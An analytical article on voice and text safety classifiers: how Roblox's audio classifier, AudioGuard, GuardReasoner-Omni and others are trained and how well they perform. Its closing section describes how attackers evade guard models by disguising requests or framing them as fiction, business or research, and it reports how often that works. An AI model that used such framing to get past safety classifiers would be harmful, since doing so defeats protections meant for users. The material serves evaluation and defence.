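Roblox's users produce 1.1 million hours of voice communication a day, according to *How Roblox Uses AI to Moderate Content on a Massive Scale* (2025). When it helped to found ROOST, Roblox (2025) said that its classifier processes up to 400,000 hours of active speech a day. Other players hear speech as it happens, so the classifier can't block abuse in advance as a text filter can. It detects abuse afterwards, within about 15 seconds. A second model then selects the consequence, from an on-screen warning up to the loss of voice chat for repeated violations.

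### Why the classifier works without a transcript

Roblox built an audio-native classifier for voice chat, which goes straight from the sound to a set of scores. An alternative was a transcript pipeline, which turns speech into text and passes the text to an ordinary classifier. Roblox already had a text filter that could do the second step, but a speech recogniser writes its transcript one token at a time, and Roblox's *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* (2024) explains that transcribing all voice chat would be too slow and expensive.

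Roblox's own accounts conflict on whether it transcribes live speech to detect abuse. Its *2024 Digital Services Act Transparency Report* and *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) both state that the platform transcribes voice chat and classifies the text in real time. The engineering post says that Roblox uses transcription only to prepare training data. The released model works on audio, but it is unclear whether the platform also classifies transcripts.

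### Real speech with machine labels

Roblox started with almost no labelled speech, and labelling enough by hand would have taken years. It used a transcript pipeline to produce the labels, since speed matters much less for recordings than for live chat:

1. Software cuts recorded voice chat into pieces at the pauses.
2. An open speech recogniser transcribes each piece.
3. Roblox's text filter, which combines a small language model with keyword rules, labels the transcript.

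If a player says "Shut up, you idiot", the recogniser transcribes the words and the filter might label them as bullying. The audio model then trains on the recording and the label. In its documentation for the first version, Roblox calls this a "synthetic data pipeline", although only the labels are machine-generated and the speech is real. Roblox used thousands of processor cores to label tens of thousands of hours of audio in a few weeks. Human moderators labelled the much smaller test sets.

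### What WavLM contributes

The first version of the classifier, from 2024, is a fine-tuned copy of WavLM, a speech model from researchers at Microsoft. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained WavLM on 94,000 hours of public recordings without human labels. Before training, software sorts similar slices of speech into numbered groups. During training, the software hides parts of a recording, and the model learns to predict the group numbers of the missing slices from the sound around them. The model produces one vector for every 20 milliseconds of sound, so a 15-second clip becomes about 750 vectors.

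Chen and colleagues also mixed background noise or a second voice into some recordings, but still trained the model to predict the main speaker's sounds. This is useful for game chat, where players talk over each other.

Roblox fine-tuned WavLM on 2,374 hours of its machine-labelled English voice chat. The model gives a separate score for each of six labels: profanity, dating and sexting, racism, bullying, other violations, and no violation. This is called multi-label classification. If $y_k$ is 1 when label $k$ applies and 0 when it doesn't, and $p_k$ is the model's probability for that label, training reduces the error

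$$L = -\sum_k \bigl[\, y_k \log p_k + (1-y_k)\log(1-p_k) \,\bigr]$$

The classifier's probabilities for different categories don't have to add up to 1, so a racist insult that includes a swear word can score 0.9 for profanity and 0.8 for racism. A model that had to choose one label would report only one of the two.

### A large teacher and a small student

Fine-tuned WavLM took 102 milliseconds to process each second of audio, which was too slow for Roblox. The company therefore used knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". The teacher's probabilities carry more information than a yes or no. For example, a probability of 0.55 for bullying indicates a borderline case.

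In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), a speech-recognition model trained on 3% of its usual data got 44.5% of short audio slices right with ordinary labels. With distillation, which used a teacher model's probabilities as the labels, it got 57.0% right, close to the 58.9% from the full dataset. *Lightweight Toxicity Detection in Spoken Language* (2023) later combined distillation with other compression methods to run a speech toxicity model on a laptop.

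In Roblox's trial, the teacher was based on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, and the student was a smaller relative of WavLM. The student had 48 million parameters, half as many as the fine-tuned model, and took 50 milliseconds to process each second of audio. Roblox reports similar accuracy for the two. It also added a detector that skips audio without speech, which reduced the classifier's workload by about 10%.

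### From one language to thirty

Roblox has released three versions. Recall in the table is at a false positive rate of 1%.

| | Version 1 (2024) | Version 2 (2025) | Version 3 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 95 million | 120 million | about 300 million |
| Languages | 1 | 8 | 30 |
| Machine-labelled audio | 2,374 hours | over 100,000 hours | 250,000 hours |
| Human-labelled training audio | none | amount not given | 29,000 hours |
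| Recall | 30.9% (English) | 59.1% (English) | 61% (all languages, weighted by use) |

Roblox trained version 2 of the model on machine labels and then fine-tuned it on human labels, because transcripts miss some of what moderators hear. Roblox's *Launching More Languages for Our Open-Source Voice Safety Model* also describes an extra layer that shortens the sequence of vectors, so version 2 needs 20% to 30% less computing time than version 1 even though it is larger.

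According to Roblox's *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026), version 3 added two categories, bringing the total to eight. One covers requests for personal information and the other covers disruptive audio, which Roblox left out of its published tests.

Version 3's recall in English is 67.9%, up from 59.1%. Its overall recall is lower, at 61%, because that figure covers 30 languages, many of them harder for the model.

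On a human-labelled test, version 1's average precision, a summary of precision over all thresholds, was 94.5%. But 57% of the clips in that test were abusive, which inflates precision as a balanced benchmark does. The 30.9% recall at a 1% false positive rate is a much better guide to how version 1 would perform in live chat.

### Large differences between languages

Roblox's documentation for version 3 of the classifier includes a table of recall and precision by language, using thresholds that produce a 1% false positive rate for each language. Recall ranges from 29.5% in Czech to 75.2% in Polish. In 11 of the table's 29 rows (Croatian and Serbian share one), the classifier misses more than 60% of abusive clips.

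The precision figures are misleading because the tests contain different amounts of abuse. Rearranging the formula for precision gives the share of abusive clips, $p$, that each pair of figures implies:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} \times \frac{\text{false positive rate}}{\text{recall}}$$

The last two columns below come from this calculation and from applying each language's recall to traffic in which 1% of clips are abusive.

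| Language | Recall | Published precision | Implied share of abusive clips | Precision if 1% are abusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 75.2% | 94.9% | 20% | 43% |
| English | 67.9% | 68.5% | 3% | 41% |
| Spanish | 59.7% | 68.7% | 4% | 38% |
| Japanese | 49.5% | 58.3% | 3% | 33% |
| Russian | 37.7% | 88.8% | 17% | 28% |
| Czech | 29.5% | 67.1% | 6% | 23% |

The classifier's published precision is higher for Russian than for English, but if abuse were equally common in both languages, a larger share of its Russian flags would be wrong. Recall is safer to compare, but swearing is easier to detect than subtle harassment, and Roblox doesn't publish the mix of abuse types in each language's test set.

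Progress since version 2 is also hard to measure. Roblox reports a 14% relative increase in recall, weighted by use, across the eight languages that both versions support. But compared with Roblox's documentation for version 2, recall is higher only in English. In German, for example, it fell from 74.1% to 67.4%. The lower figures don't prove that the model got worse in the other seven languages, because the tests have evidently changed. The implied share of abusive clips in Portuguese fell from about 9% to 3%, and the new categories changed what counts as abuse.

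Roblox's reported gains don't rule out losses in less common languages, because a weighted average can hide them. If English had 90% of the weight and the other seven languages shared the rest equally, the published figures would produce exactly the 14% rise in recall and 5% rise in precision that Roblox reports. An operator with mostly German or Japanese users should test both versions before switching.

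### False alarms in live chat

A day with 400,000 hours of speech contains 96 million 15-second clips. If 1% of them were abusive, version 3's recall of 61% and false positive rate of 1% would have these results:

| | Abusive clips | Harmless clips |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 960,000 | 95,040,000 |
| Flagged | 585,600 | 950,400 |

If we assume that 1% of clips are abusive, only 38% of the flags would be correct. That share would rise to 65% if 3% of clips were abusive.

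At the classifier's false positive rate, a player who spoke for an hour without breaking any rule could expect 2.4 false alarms, since an hour of speech contains 240 clips. If an operator warned players after every flag, they would soon learn to ignore the warnings. To avoid this, the operator could raise the threshold or act only after several flags. Roblox used what it calls conservative thresholds when it introduced warnings for the first version, and it lets users appeal.

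Roblox used its own voice chat to calibrate version 2's scores for each category and language. On a service where abuse is rarer or people speak differently, the same score could indicate a different likelihood of abuse, so the operator would have to choose its own thresholds. Version 3's software cuts off recordings after 30 seconds, so an operator has to split longer speech into clips.

### Errors inherited from the labels

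Systematic labelling errors are more serious than random ones, which tend to cancel out over thousands of hours of audio. If the recogniser regularly transcribes a harmless word in a particular accent as a slur, the audio model can learn to flag that word in that accent, even though the audio model never produces a transcript itself.

*Enhancing Multilingual Voice Toxicity Detection with Speech-Text Alignment* (Liu, Nandwana and colleagues, 2024) used Whisper for the transcription step at Roblox. Whisper sometimes transcribes words that nobody said. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites research that found unsupported content in about 1% of transcripts, and 38% of those cases were potentially harmful or misleading. In another study it cites, Whisper produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. Much of that text was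 harmless, such as repeated acknowledgements and subtitle phrases, so the text filter would usually still label the recording correctly.

The text filter may be a larger problem than transcription errors. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) checked 1,954 English and Spanish clips and found mistakes in 21% of the machine transcripts. Correcting the transcripts improved the text classifiers' overall accuracy slightly but barely changed how often they wrongly flagged clips that mentioned groups such as women or Muslims, so the bias came from the classifiers. Bell and colleagues didn't test Roblox's filter, but a filter with the same bias would pass it on to the audio model through the labels, even if the transcripts were accurate.

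A text filter also catches some kinds of abuse much more easily than others. Liu, Nandwana and colleagues measured average precision on 493 hours of human-labelled English speech. In the table, "text alignment" is a training method that moves the audio model's internal vector for a clip closer to a language model's vector for the clip's transcript. Once trained, the classifier needs only the audio.

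| Category | Hours in the test | Ordinary training | With text alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 316 | 93.8 | 95.4 |
| Racism | 54 | 66.3 | 77.3 |
| Bullying | 73 | 37.2 | 40.8 |
| Dating and sexting | 57 | 35.4 | 37.9 |

Profanity is very common in the test, which raises its average precision. Racism is about as common as dating, but the model detects it far better. The researchers attribute this to keywords, since a slur is often enough to identify racism, while a sexual approach can consist entirely of ordinary words. According to PC Gamer's *'Humans still surpass machines'*, Roblox staff said at a developers' conference that a list of 50 keywords captures the vast majority of offences. They considered people better at judging borderline and rare cases.

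Human labels can correct some of these errors, but they cover only about a tenth of version 3's training audio. They matter most for abuse that a transcript can't show. For example, *Beyond Content* (Ba, Yi and colleagues, 2026) labels 6,728 clips as harmful only because of how the speaker sounds.

### When the rules change

Roblox's labels go out of date whenever it changes its voice policy. For version 2 of the classifier, the company gave the old labels their own classification head, so the shared layers could still learn about speech from the older recordings while the main head learned only the current rules.

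Some policy changes don't require retraining the classifier. In February 2026, Roblox merged its rules on harassment and discrimination, but version 3 still scores the two separately. An operator with the merged rule can use the higher of the two scores, and a service for adults can ignore the profanity score. But an operator can't instruct the model to allow swearing at the game and forbid swearing at other players, as it could with a policy-adaptive text classifier. To make that distinction, it would need to train the model further on recordings labelled under the new rule, which the Apache 2.0 licence permits.

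### Did abuse fall?

Roblox said that reports of severe voice abuse fell by 15.3% and violations per minute of speech fell by 11.4% after the first rollout. When it announced version 3, it said that US abuse reports per hour of speech had dropped by more than 50%, but that was the change after the first version and its warnings launched, not the effect of version 3.

The drop in reports is a good sign, and because it is measured per hour of speech, it can't be explained by people talking less. But Roblox made more than 40 safety changes in 2024 and gives no comparison with similar users who had no classifier, so the classifier may not have caused the whole drop. Even if it did, the figures would not separate the effect of accurate detection from the effect of players knowing that software was listening.

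Reports are also an imperfect measure of abuse. *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games* (2015) analysed a few million reports from the game League of Legends and found that players seldom reported abuse unless the game urged them to. Roblox players might report less because they expect the software to act, even if they hear as much abuse as before.

The fall in violations per minute avoids that problem, but if Roblox counted violations with the classifier itself, the figure would also fall when players learned to use words it misses. Human moderators could check this by labelling random samples of speech from before and after the launch. A randomised trial could then isolate the effect of the warnings by running the classifier on everyone but warning only half of the players it flags.

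## How AudioGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni judge more than the words

Roblox's classifier works on sound, but most of its training labels came from transcripts, so it had little chance to learn about harm that the words don't show. A transcript leaves out the speaker's tone and identity and any sound that isn't speech. Sometimes the words and the voice are each acceptable alone but harmful together. The table gives invented examples.

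| What happens | What the transcript shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A man threatens his neighbour | "Lovely dog. I'd keep an eye on it." | The menacing tone |
| A caller imitates a well-known politician | "Polling stations close at noon today." | Whose voice it seems to be |
| A child takes part in a sexual conversation | Words that two adults might exchange | The speaker's age |
| Someone fires a gun during a livestream | Nothing | The shots and the screams |

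Two classifiers from early 2026 try to catch such harm. AudioGuard scores the sound and the words with separate models and combines the scores by rule. GuardReasoner-Omni passes the recording to a single model, which writes its reasoning and then a verdict.

### AudioGuard's two paths

Training one model for the whole task would require many recordings with labels for both sound and meaning, which are expensive to collect. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) therefore splits the task between two modules that can run at the same time.

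SoundGuard works on the raw audio waveform. It starts with ECAPA-TDNN, an existing network trained to tell voices apart. A small network on top of it scores each cue separately, between 0 and 1. The cues include the voices of more than 6,000 public figures, a child's voice, and harmful sounds such as gunfire, crashes and cries of distress.

ContentGuard judges what is said. It uses OpenAI's Whisper to transcribe the speech, then TextGuard, a fine-tuned version of Google's small Gemma 3 model, labels the transcript as safe or assigns it to one of 15 categories, such as fraud or sexual content. Kang and colleagues derived these categories from platforms' policies, but TextGuard learns them in training and doesn't take an operator's own policy as input. To prepare TextGuard for transcription errors, the team converted training texts into speech and back into text, which raised its accuracy from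 90.2% to 93.6% on their main speech test.

An operator then writes rules that combine the scores. If $s_k$ is SoundGuard's score for cue $k$, $c_\ell$ is TextGuard's score for category $\ell$, and each $\tau$ is a threshold, rule $r$ applies when

$$\bigwedge_{k \in S_r} (s_k \geq \tau_k) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{\ell \in C_r} (c_\ell \geq \tau_\ell)$$

The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", so every score in the rule must reach its threshold. Suppose a rule blocks sexual content in a child's voice, with both thresholds at 0.5. A clip that scores 0.92 for a child's voice and 0.81 for sexual content meets both conditions. If the same words are spoken in a voice that scores only 0.08 for a child's voice, the rule doesn't apply, and a dating service for adults could allow the clip. Another rule could cover only gunfire and apply even if nobody speaks.

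The operator can change the rules without retraining either module, and can run one module alone. A voice-cloning service, for example, might need only SoundGuard to check whose voice a customer has uploaded.

Requiring two scores makes false alarms rarer and misses more common, as running two classifiers in sequence does. But when adults talk about sex, TextGuard's score is usually correctly high, so only the voice score can prevent a false alarm. If each module has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%, and their errors are independent, the rule about children would wrongly block 1.8% of clips in which adults talk about sex and 0.04% of clips in which an adult says something harmless.

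SoundGuard's list of cues also has gaps. It identifies whom a voice resembles, so a genuine interview with a politician gets the same label as a clone. A rule against misinformation in public figures' voices could block the politician's own speech. A fraudster who clones a customer's daughter would escape the same rule, because her voice isn't on the list. There is also no cue for tone, so the threat about the dog would probably pass both modules.

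Kang and colleagues' paper doesn't link to any weights for AudioGuard, so AudioGuard doesn't meet the definition of an open-weight classifier. Another team could still download Whisper, Gemma 3 and the speaker network and rebuild the design with its own training data.

### AudioSafetyBench: synthetic voices and real sound effects

Kang and colleagues tested AudioGuard on their own benchmark, AudioSafetyBench. They collected the published policies of more than 20 audio platforms, including Spotify, Zoom, Discord and Twitch, and used a language model to extract the rules. The resulting taxonomy covers harmful words, harmful sounds, imitation of known voices, and combinations of voice and content.

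Language models wrote the lines for the spoken clips, and the team produced the speech with text-to-speech and voice-cloning software. The team also collected recordings of harmful sounds from public sources and sound-effect libraries, and mixed some of them with speech.

The team doesn't report what share of the clips is synthetic speech, but it can be estimated for the English part. Of the 13,535 English clips, 8,550 test spoken content, half of them unsafe and half harmless but deliberately difficult, such as news reports about crime. If the rest contain only sounds, synthetic speech makes up about 63% of the English clips. Some categories would be hard to cover without synthetic speech, since nobody could ethically record children speaking sexual lines.

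Three people checked the clips, and the team kept only those that all three agreed on. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the borderline cases that moderators find hardest.

The comparison below gives accuracy, in per cent, on three sets from AudioSafetyBench. The average also includes four existing tests, one of which Kang and Li had helped to create. An answer counts as correct only if both the sound label and the content label are right. ElevenLabs is a commercial voice generator.

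| System | Speech | Sounds without speech | ElevenLabs voices | Average of seven tests | Seconds per clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioGuard | 83.2 | 87.6 | 89.0 | 87.1 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3 | 35.7 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 74.0 | 3.2 |
| GPT-Audio | 28.9 | 72.0 | 40.0 | 67.2 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 24.5 | 60.7 | 36.2 | 57.5 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3n | 19.4 | 37.9 | 42.7 | 52.4 | 0.8 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 23.5 | 59.7 | 10.3 | 49.9 | 1.0 |

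AudioGuard was more accurate than every general-purpose audio model but slower than two of them. Gemini 3 and GPT-Audio took longer than AudioGuard, partly because of network delay, since they were accessed over the internet while AudioGuard ran on a local graphics card.

The large lead on speech comes mostly from judging the voice rather than the words. On content alone, Gemini 3 was right 93.4% of the time and TextGuard 93.6%. On the voice alone, Gemini 3 was right 35.7% of the time and SoundGuard 83.2%. Each general-purpose model had to name the celebrity, and the scoring software accepted only an exact match. SoundGuard had learned a fixed list of names, while Gemini 3 had to produce the name unaided and may sometimes have declined to identify a real person. A platform that only needs to know whether a child is speaking can't tell from the voice average which system would work better.

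The size of the lead is also uncertain because some of the published figures contradict each other. A score that requires two correct labels can't be higher than the score for either label alone. Yet on the ElevenLabs voices, AudioGuard scores 89.0% for getting both labels right and only 79.0% for the sound label alone. If the lower figure is right, its lead over Gemini 3 on that set is at most six points, not 16. On sounds without speech, the two measures should be identical, but Gemini 3 scores 74.9% on one and 57.3% on the other. AudioGuard comes first on either set of figures.

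Performance also depends heavily on the thresholds. Average accuracy on the three AudioSafetyBench sets was 86.6% with every threshold at 0.5, but 40.4% at 0.9 and 35.8% at 0.1. Kang and colleagues report no false positive rates, so an operator who needs few false alarms can't tell how much harmful content the system would still catch.

TextGuard was trained only on English. Its F1 was 86.2 in English, 69.2 in French and 56.2 in Hindi. Kang and colleagues describe this as strong transfer because the scores in the 16 languages other than English are 13 to 17 points above those of the original Gemma model. But if half the lines in each language are unsafe, as in the English set, a program that flagged every line would have an F1 of about 67, and TextGuard would beat it in only three of those 16 languages.

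### GuardReasoner-Omni: one model that explains itself

In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) object to transcript pipelines because transcripts discard hostile tone, urgency and background sounds. Their model accepts text, images, video and audio, and classifies both user requests and chatbot responses as harmful or harmless. They released versions with 3 and 7 billion parameters, both fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Omni, a general-purpose model from Alibaba. GuardReasoner-Omni's standard prompt has no place for an operator's policy.

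GuardReasoner-Omni's training set has 181,000 examples from public safety datasets, three of which contain audio. The examples already had labels but no reasoning, so Zhu and colleagues gave each example and its correct labels to a larger model and asked it to explain the labels step by step. A second model checked the explanation for gaps and errors, and the first revised it. GuardReasoner-Omni then learned to reproduce the explanations and the labels. Because the larger model was given the correct labels, some explanations may justify a label that it would not have reached alone.

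The next stage was reinforcement learning on difficult examples. The model answered each training example eight times, and the team kept the examples on which the answers were neither all correct nor all wrong. It then rewarded new answers as follows:

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} - R_{\text{con}}$$

$R_{\text{acc}}$ is half a point for each correct label, one for the request and one for the response. $R_{\text{con}}$ is a penalty for length, which applies only if both labels are correct. For an answer of $L$ tokens,

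$$R_{\text{con}} = 0.4 \times \tanh\left(\frac{\max(0,\ L-250)}{250}\right)$$

A fully correct answer scores 1 point if it is at most 250 tokens long and about 0.70 at 500 tokens. An answer in the wrong format scores 0. The length penalty uses the function tanh, which never exceeds 1, so even a very long correct answer scores at least 0.6, more than the 0.5 for getting only one label right. Shortening the reasoning therefore doesn't raise the score if it makes a label wrong. Training compares each answer's score with the average for its group and makes above-average answers more likely.

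For the 7-billion-parameter model, this stage raised average F1 from 85.4 to 86.4 on requests and from 71.8 to 72.9 on responses. It also shortened the average answer from 280 tokens to 177. A version trained without the length penalty was about as accurate, but its answers stayed at 280 tokens.

The table shows F1 on audio requests, with Alibaba's larger Qwen3-Omni for comparison.

| Test | Clips | GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | Qwen3-Omni 30B |
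|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | 100 | 100 |
| Jailbreak-AudioBench | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| VA-SafetyBench | 2,916 | 98 | 95 |
| Nemotron | 1,928 | 80 | 82 |
| MuTox | 1,148 | 45 | 35 |
| Average, weighted by size | | 86 | 84 |

The choice of tests makes the model appear to do better on audio than on text requests, where its average is 82. AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so a program that flagged everything would also score 100. VA-SafetyBench, another set on which both models score very high, supplies 39% of the clips.

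A fairer comparison is between the Nemotron audio set and Aegis 2.0, a text set. Both have 1,928 requests and 813 responses, which suggests that the audio set is a spoken version of the text. By this measure, the classifier is somewhat less accurate on spoken requests than on written ones. The 7-billion-parameter model's F1 was 86.5 on the written requests and 80.3 on the audio, and the smaller model's F1 was five points lower on the audio.

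None of these tests presents the same sentence in a friendly voice and a threatening one. The paper's worked examples cover text, images and video, but not audio. GuardReasoner-Omni can receive information about tone, which a transcript pipeline can't, but its scores don't show that it uses it.

### Two other designs: VoiceSHIELD and Clef-omni

VoiceSHIELD, from March 2026, is much smaller and has a narrower purpose. It detects malicious commands to voice assistants, such as a caller who pretends to be an administrator and asks for a password. Whisper has an encoder, which turns sound into vectors, and a decoder, which writes the transcript from them. Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *VoiceSHIELD-Small*, left both parts unchanged and added a small classification head to the encoder. If the encoder produces vectors $e_1$ to $e_T$, the head receives their average:

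$$h = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t$$

The head has only about 130,000 parameters. Classification takes 90 to 120 milliseconds on a mid-range graphics card, or 280 to 350 milliseconds when the software also writes a transcript. The weights are available under the permissive MIT licence.

Averaging the vectors is fast, but it may dilute a short command. The software extends every clip to 30 seconds, which gives about 1,500 vectors, and a two-second command fills only 100 of them. In a test of 947 clips, VoiceSHIELD missed seven of the 300 malicious ones and wrongly flagged one of the 647 safe ones. Two of the seven missed clips were shorter than two seconds, and four had heavy background noise.

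These error rates are very low, but professional actors recorded the clips in studios, all in English. The safe examples that Ranjan and colleagues quote, such as a request to set a timer, differ from the malicious ones in wording. The paper doesn't compare VoiceSHIELD with a text classifier on the same clips, so the main benefit of working on the sound may be speed.

Clef-omni takes the single-model approach further. Cloudflare's *Introducing Clef-omni with full multimodality* (2026) presents it as a decision model that handles audio, video, images and text in one pipeline. According to Le Fil IA's *Cloudflare présente Clef-omni* (2026), Cloudflare removed Qwen3-Omni's speech generator, froze the rest and trained LoRA adapters on top. Clef-omni has 30 billion parameters, uses 3 billion at a time, and its weights are available under the Apache 2.0 licence.

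An operator sends the content with up to 64 questions, and the model returns a probability for each possible answer. Cloudflare calibrated these probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. If the right answer is "no", a "yes" probability of 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.81 and one of 0.6 gets 0.36, which discourages overconfidence. The hosted version accepts up to four audio clips of five minutes each and scores a 21-second video with sound in about 1.5 seconds.

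With Clef-omni, an operator could ask whether a speaker sounds like a child and, separately, whether the conversation is sexual, then combine the two probabilities with a rule like AudioGuard's. The result depends on how well the model interprets audio. Its base model, Qwen3-Omni, did poorly on AudioSafetyBench's speech set and on MuTox before Cloudflare trained the adapters. The adapters may have improved its performance, but an operator would need to test the model on its own recordings to find out.

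### Separate modules or one model?

AudioGuard's modules suit policies that name a specific combination, such as a child's voice with sexual content. A moderator can see which scores triggered a rule, and the operator can retrain one module without changing the other. But someone has to choose the cues in advance. A single model could in principle recognise a polite sentence as a threat from how the speaker says it, even if nobody has defined a cue for menace.

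It is less clear whether single models do this in practice. OmniGuard, an earlier classifier for the same four media, provides some evidence. In *OMNIGUARD*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained it on about 210,000 examples, again with explanations from larger models. They then retrained it several times, leaving out one medium each time. The version trained without audio examples averaged an F1 of 65.1 on two audio tests, compared with 65.8 for the full version, which was trained on more than 23,000 audio examples.

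Most of what a model learns about harmful text seems to carry over to speech, which helps developers who have few labelled recordings. The result also suggests that the model relied on the words, because training on audio should have helped more if tone or background sound had mattered much in these tests.

So far, the modules have better evidence for judging voices and sound effects, and there is no evidence that either design can judge tone. An operator could also add SoundGuard's labels, such as "speaker: child", to the transcript and pass it to a policy-adaptive text classifier. The classifier could then apply a written policy that covers both the words and the sounds, though Kang and colleagues didn't test this.

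### Do synthetic voices predict results on recorded speech?

One of OmniGuard's two audio tests, WildGuard-TTS, contains chatbot prompts from the WildGuard dataset, converted to audio with a text-to-speech model. The other, MuTox, contains recordings of people speaking, with human labels for toxicity. The table shows F1 in per cent.

| Model | WildGuard-TTS (synthetic) | MuTox (recorded) |
|---|---|---|
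| OmniGuard 3B | 88.4 | 41.8 |
| OmniGuard 7B | 87.8 | 43.7 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 78.8 | 30.8 |
| Kimi-Audio 7B | 77.4 | 37.5 |

Every model's score on the recorded speech in MuTox is about half its score on the synthetic speech, or less. Part of the drop arises because toxic clips are rarer in MuTox, which lowers F1. The published accuracy figures are consistent with about 44% harmful clips in the synthetic set and 16% in MuTox. If those shares are right, the larger OmniGuard also makes more mistakes on MuTox, with recall falling from about 88% to 60% and the false positive rate rising from about 10% to 22%.

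A lack of recorded training examples doesn't explain this, because OmniGuard trained on 13,617 recorded clips from MuTox and 10,000 synthetic ones. GuardReasoner-Omni also trained on MuTox data and scored only 45.

However, something other than the voices may be the main cause of the drop. WildGuard-TTS contains chatbot requests, many of which state a harmful aim in complete sentences. MuTox covers toxic speech, where a verdict can depend on slang, context or whom the speaker is referring to. The two sets differ in subject, labelling rules and sound quality, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

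Synthetic tests seem to predict how models rank better than they predict the models' error rates. In the table, the two OmniGuard models take the top two places on each set, and GPT-4o comes third. But rankings can also reverse, as when Qwen3-Omni beat GuardReasoner-Omni by two points on the Nemotron set and lost to it by ten on MuTox.

Another risk is that a classifier could learn the sound of the speech-synthesis software if the same software produced the voices for training and testing. HaloGuard 2.0 had the same problem in text, when its classifier learned to recognise which model had written an example. Kang and colleagues don't report whether SoundGuard's training voices came from different software than its test voices. Their noise test added background sounds to the same synthetic voices, which lowered AudioGuard's accuracy on speech from 83.2% to 79.3%, but it doesn't show whether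 SoundGuard had learned the sound of the software.

A direct test would compare a classifier's errors on the same sentences spoken by people and by a speech generator, with the same microphones and background noise. To test tone, speakers could say each sentence once as a joke and once as a threat. A transcript pipeline would give both versions the same verdict, so any classifier that reliably told them apart would be using more than the words.

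## Text that evades classifiers, and what reduces it

A disguised text has to get past the classifier and still make sense to its recipient, whether a person on a forum or a chatbot behind a guard model. The second requirement limits the attacker. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 answer difficult science questions under two kinds of disguise that split up the request and obscured the reply. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other, so an attacker who gets past the classifier may receive a much worse answer. The difference between the two results also suggests that some disguises reduce accuracy less than others, and attackers can look for those.

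### Public prompts and newly written ones

A classifier is least reliable on harmful text that resembles none of its training examples. Public benchmarks can hide this weakness because developers often train on data from the same sources. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open guard models for this, using 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but classified only 33.8% of the new ones correctly.

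For some models, the accuracy figures make the problem look worse than it is. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the new ones were. A lenient classifier labels nearly every harmless prompt correctly, so its accuracy falls on the new set even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts in both. Recall, which is that share, avoids this effect and can be estimated from Young's totals. The table gives ranges because the number of harmless new prompts each model labeled correctly is unknown. All figures are percentages.

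| Classifier | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 90–91 | 29–36 |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 84–85 | 37–44 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 82–83 | 43–50 |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8 | 24.1 | 48–49 | 19–26 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5 | 29.7 | 32–34 | 24–32 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 49–51 | 46–53 |
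| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 21–22 | 19–27 |

The top four models caught a much smaller share of the harmful prompts in the new set. Llama Guard 3 caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its 26-point drop in accuracy comes from the different mix of prompts. Granite Guardian 3.2 classified only half of the harmful prompts correctly in either set, although Young praises it for generalising best. It let 12.5% of them through and apparently gave no usable verdict on the remaining 38%.

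Memorisation could explain the large drops, but Young acknowledges that the test can't prove it. The drops could also come from a difference in the prompts, since more than half of the new ones present a request as business, research or another ordinary need for information. A tester could separate the two explanations by writing new prompts in the style of the public ones and checking whether recall still falls.

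Some of the new labels are also open to dispute. One of Young's examples of hard new prompts is a question about which security measures protect against social engineering (manipulating people into giving away access or information). Many policies would allow that question. The annotators agreed closely with one another, but a classifier that follows a different policy would still be marked wrong. Older benchmarks have the same problem. When Astroware reviewed HaloGuard 1.0's apparent misses, it judged 77% of them to be harmless prompts mislabeled as harmful.

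Developers can measure how much overlap with their training data raises a test score. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a guard model that caught 80.6% of the attacks in a public test set. It caught 99.6% of the attacks in one category that had also appeared in training, and 78.4% of the 9,000 attacks outside that category. The overlap therefore added only about two points to the total, although the score on the affected category was close to meaningless as a test. The developers also do not treat the model's 99.9% recall on Russian attacks as evidence of generalisation, because part of that set was also in the training data.

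### Fictional and professional framing

A request inside a story or a work assignment shares many features with text that a classifier has learned to treat as harmless, because novelists write about crime and security staff ask how break-ins happen. The classifier also can't check whether someone who claims to be a security tester is telling the truth.

Young's ten models had an average error rate of 96.8% on prompts with a business framing and 76.6% on those with a research framing. Their average was between 9% and 28% on the categories of JailbreakBench, a public set of prompts whose harmful aims are more explicit. The 96.8% figure is rough because there were only 28 business prompts, but even the best model caught only a quarter of them.

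This weakness to framing extends to prompts that were already public. Young found 291 prompts that got past at least seven of the ten models, and most of these prompts were role-play or research requests. Only 145 of all the test prompts were new, so at least half of the 291 came from public collections. Some of the role-play prompts had circulated since 2022 or 2023. Publishing an attack evidently doesn't ensure that classifiers learn to recognise it.

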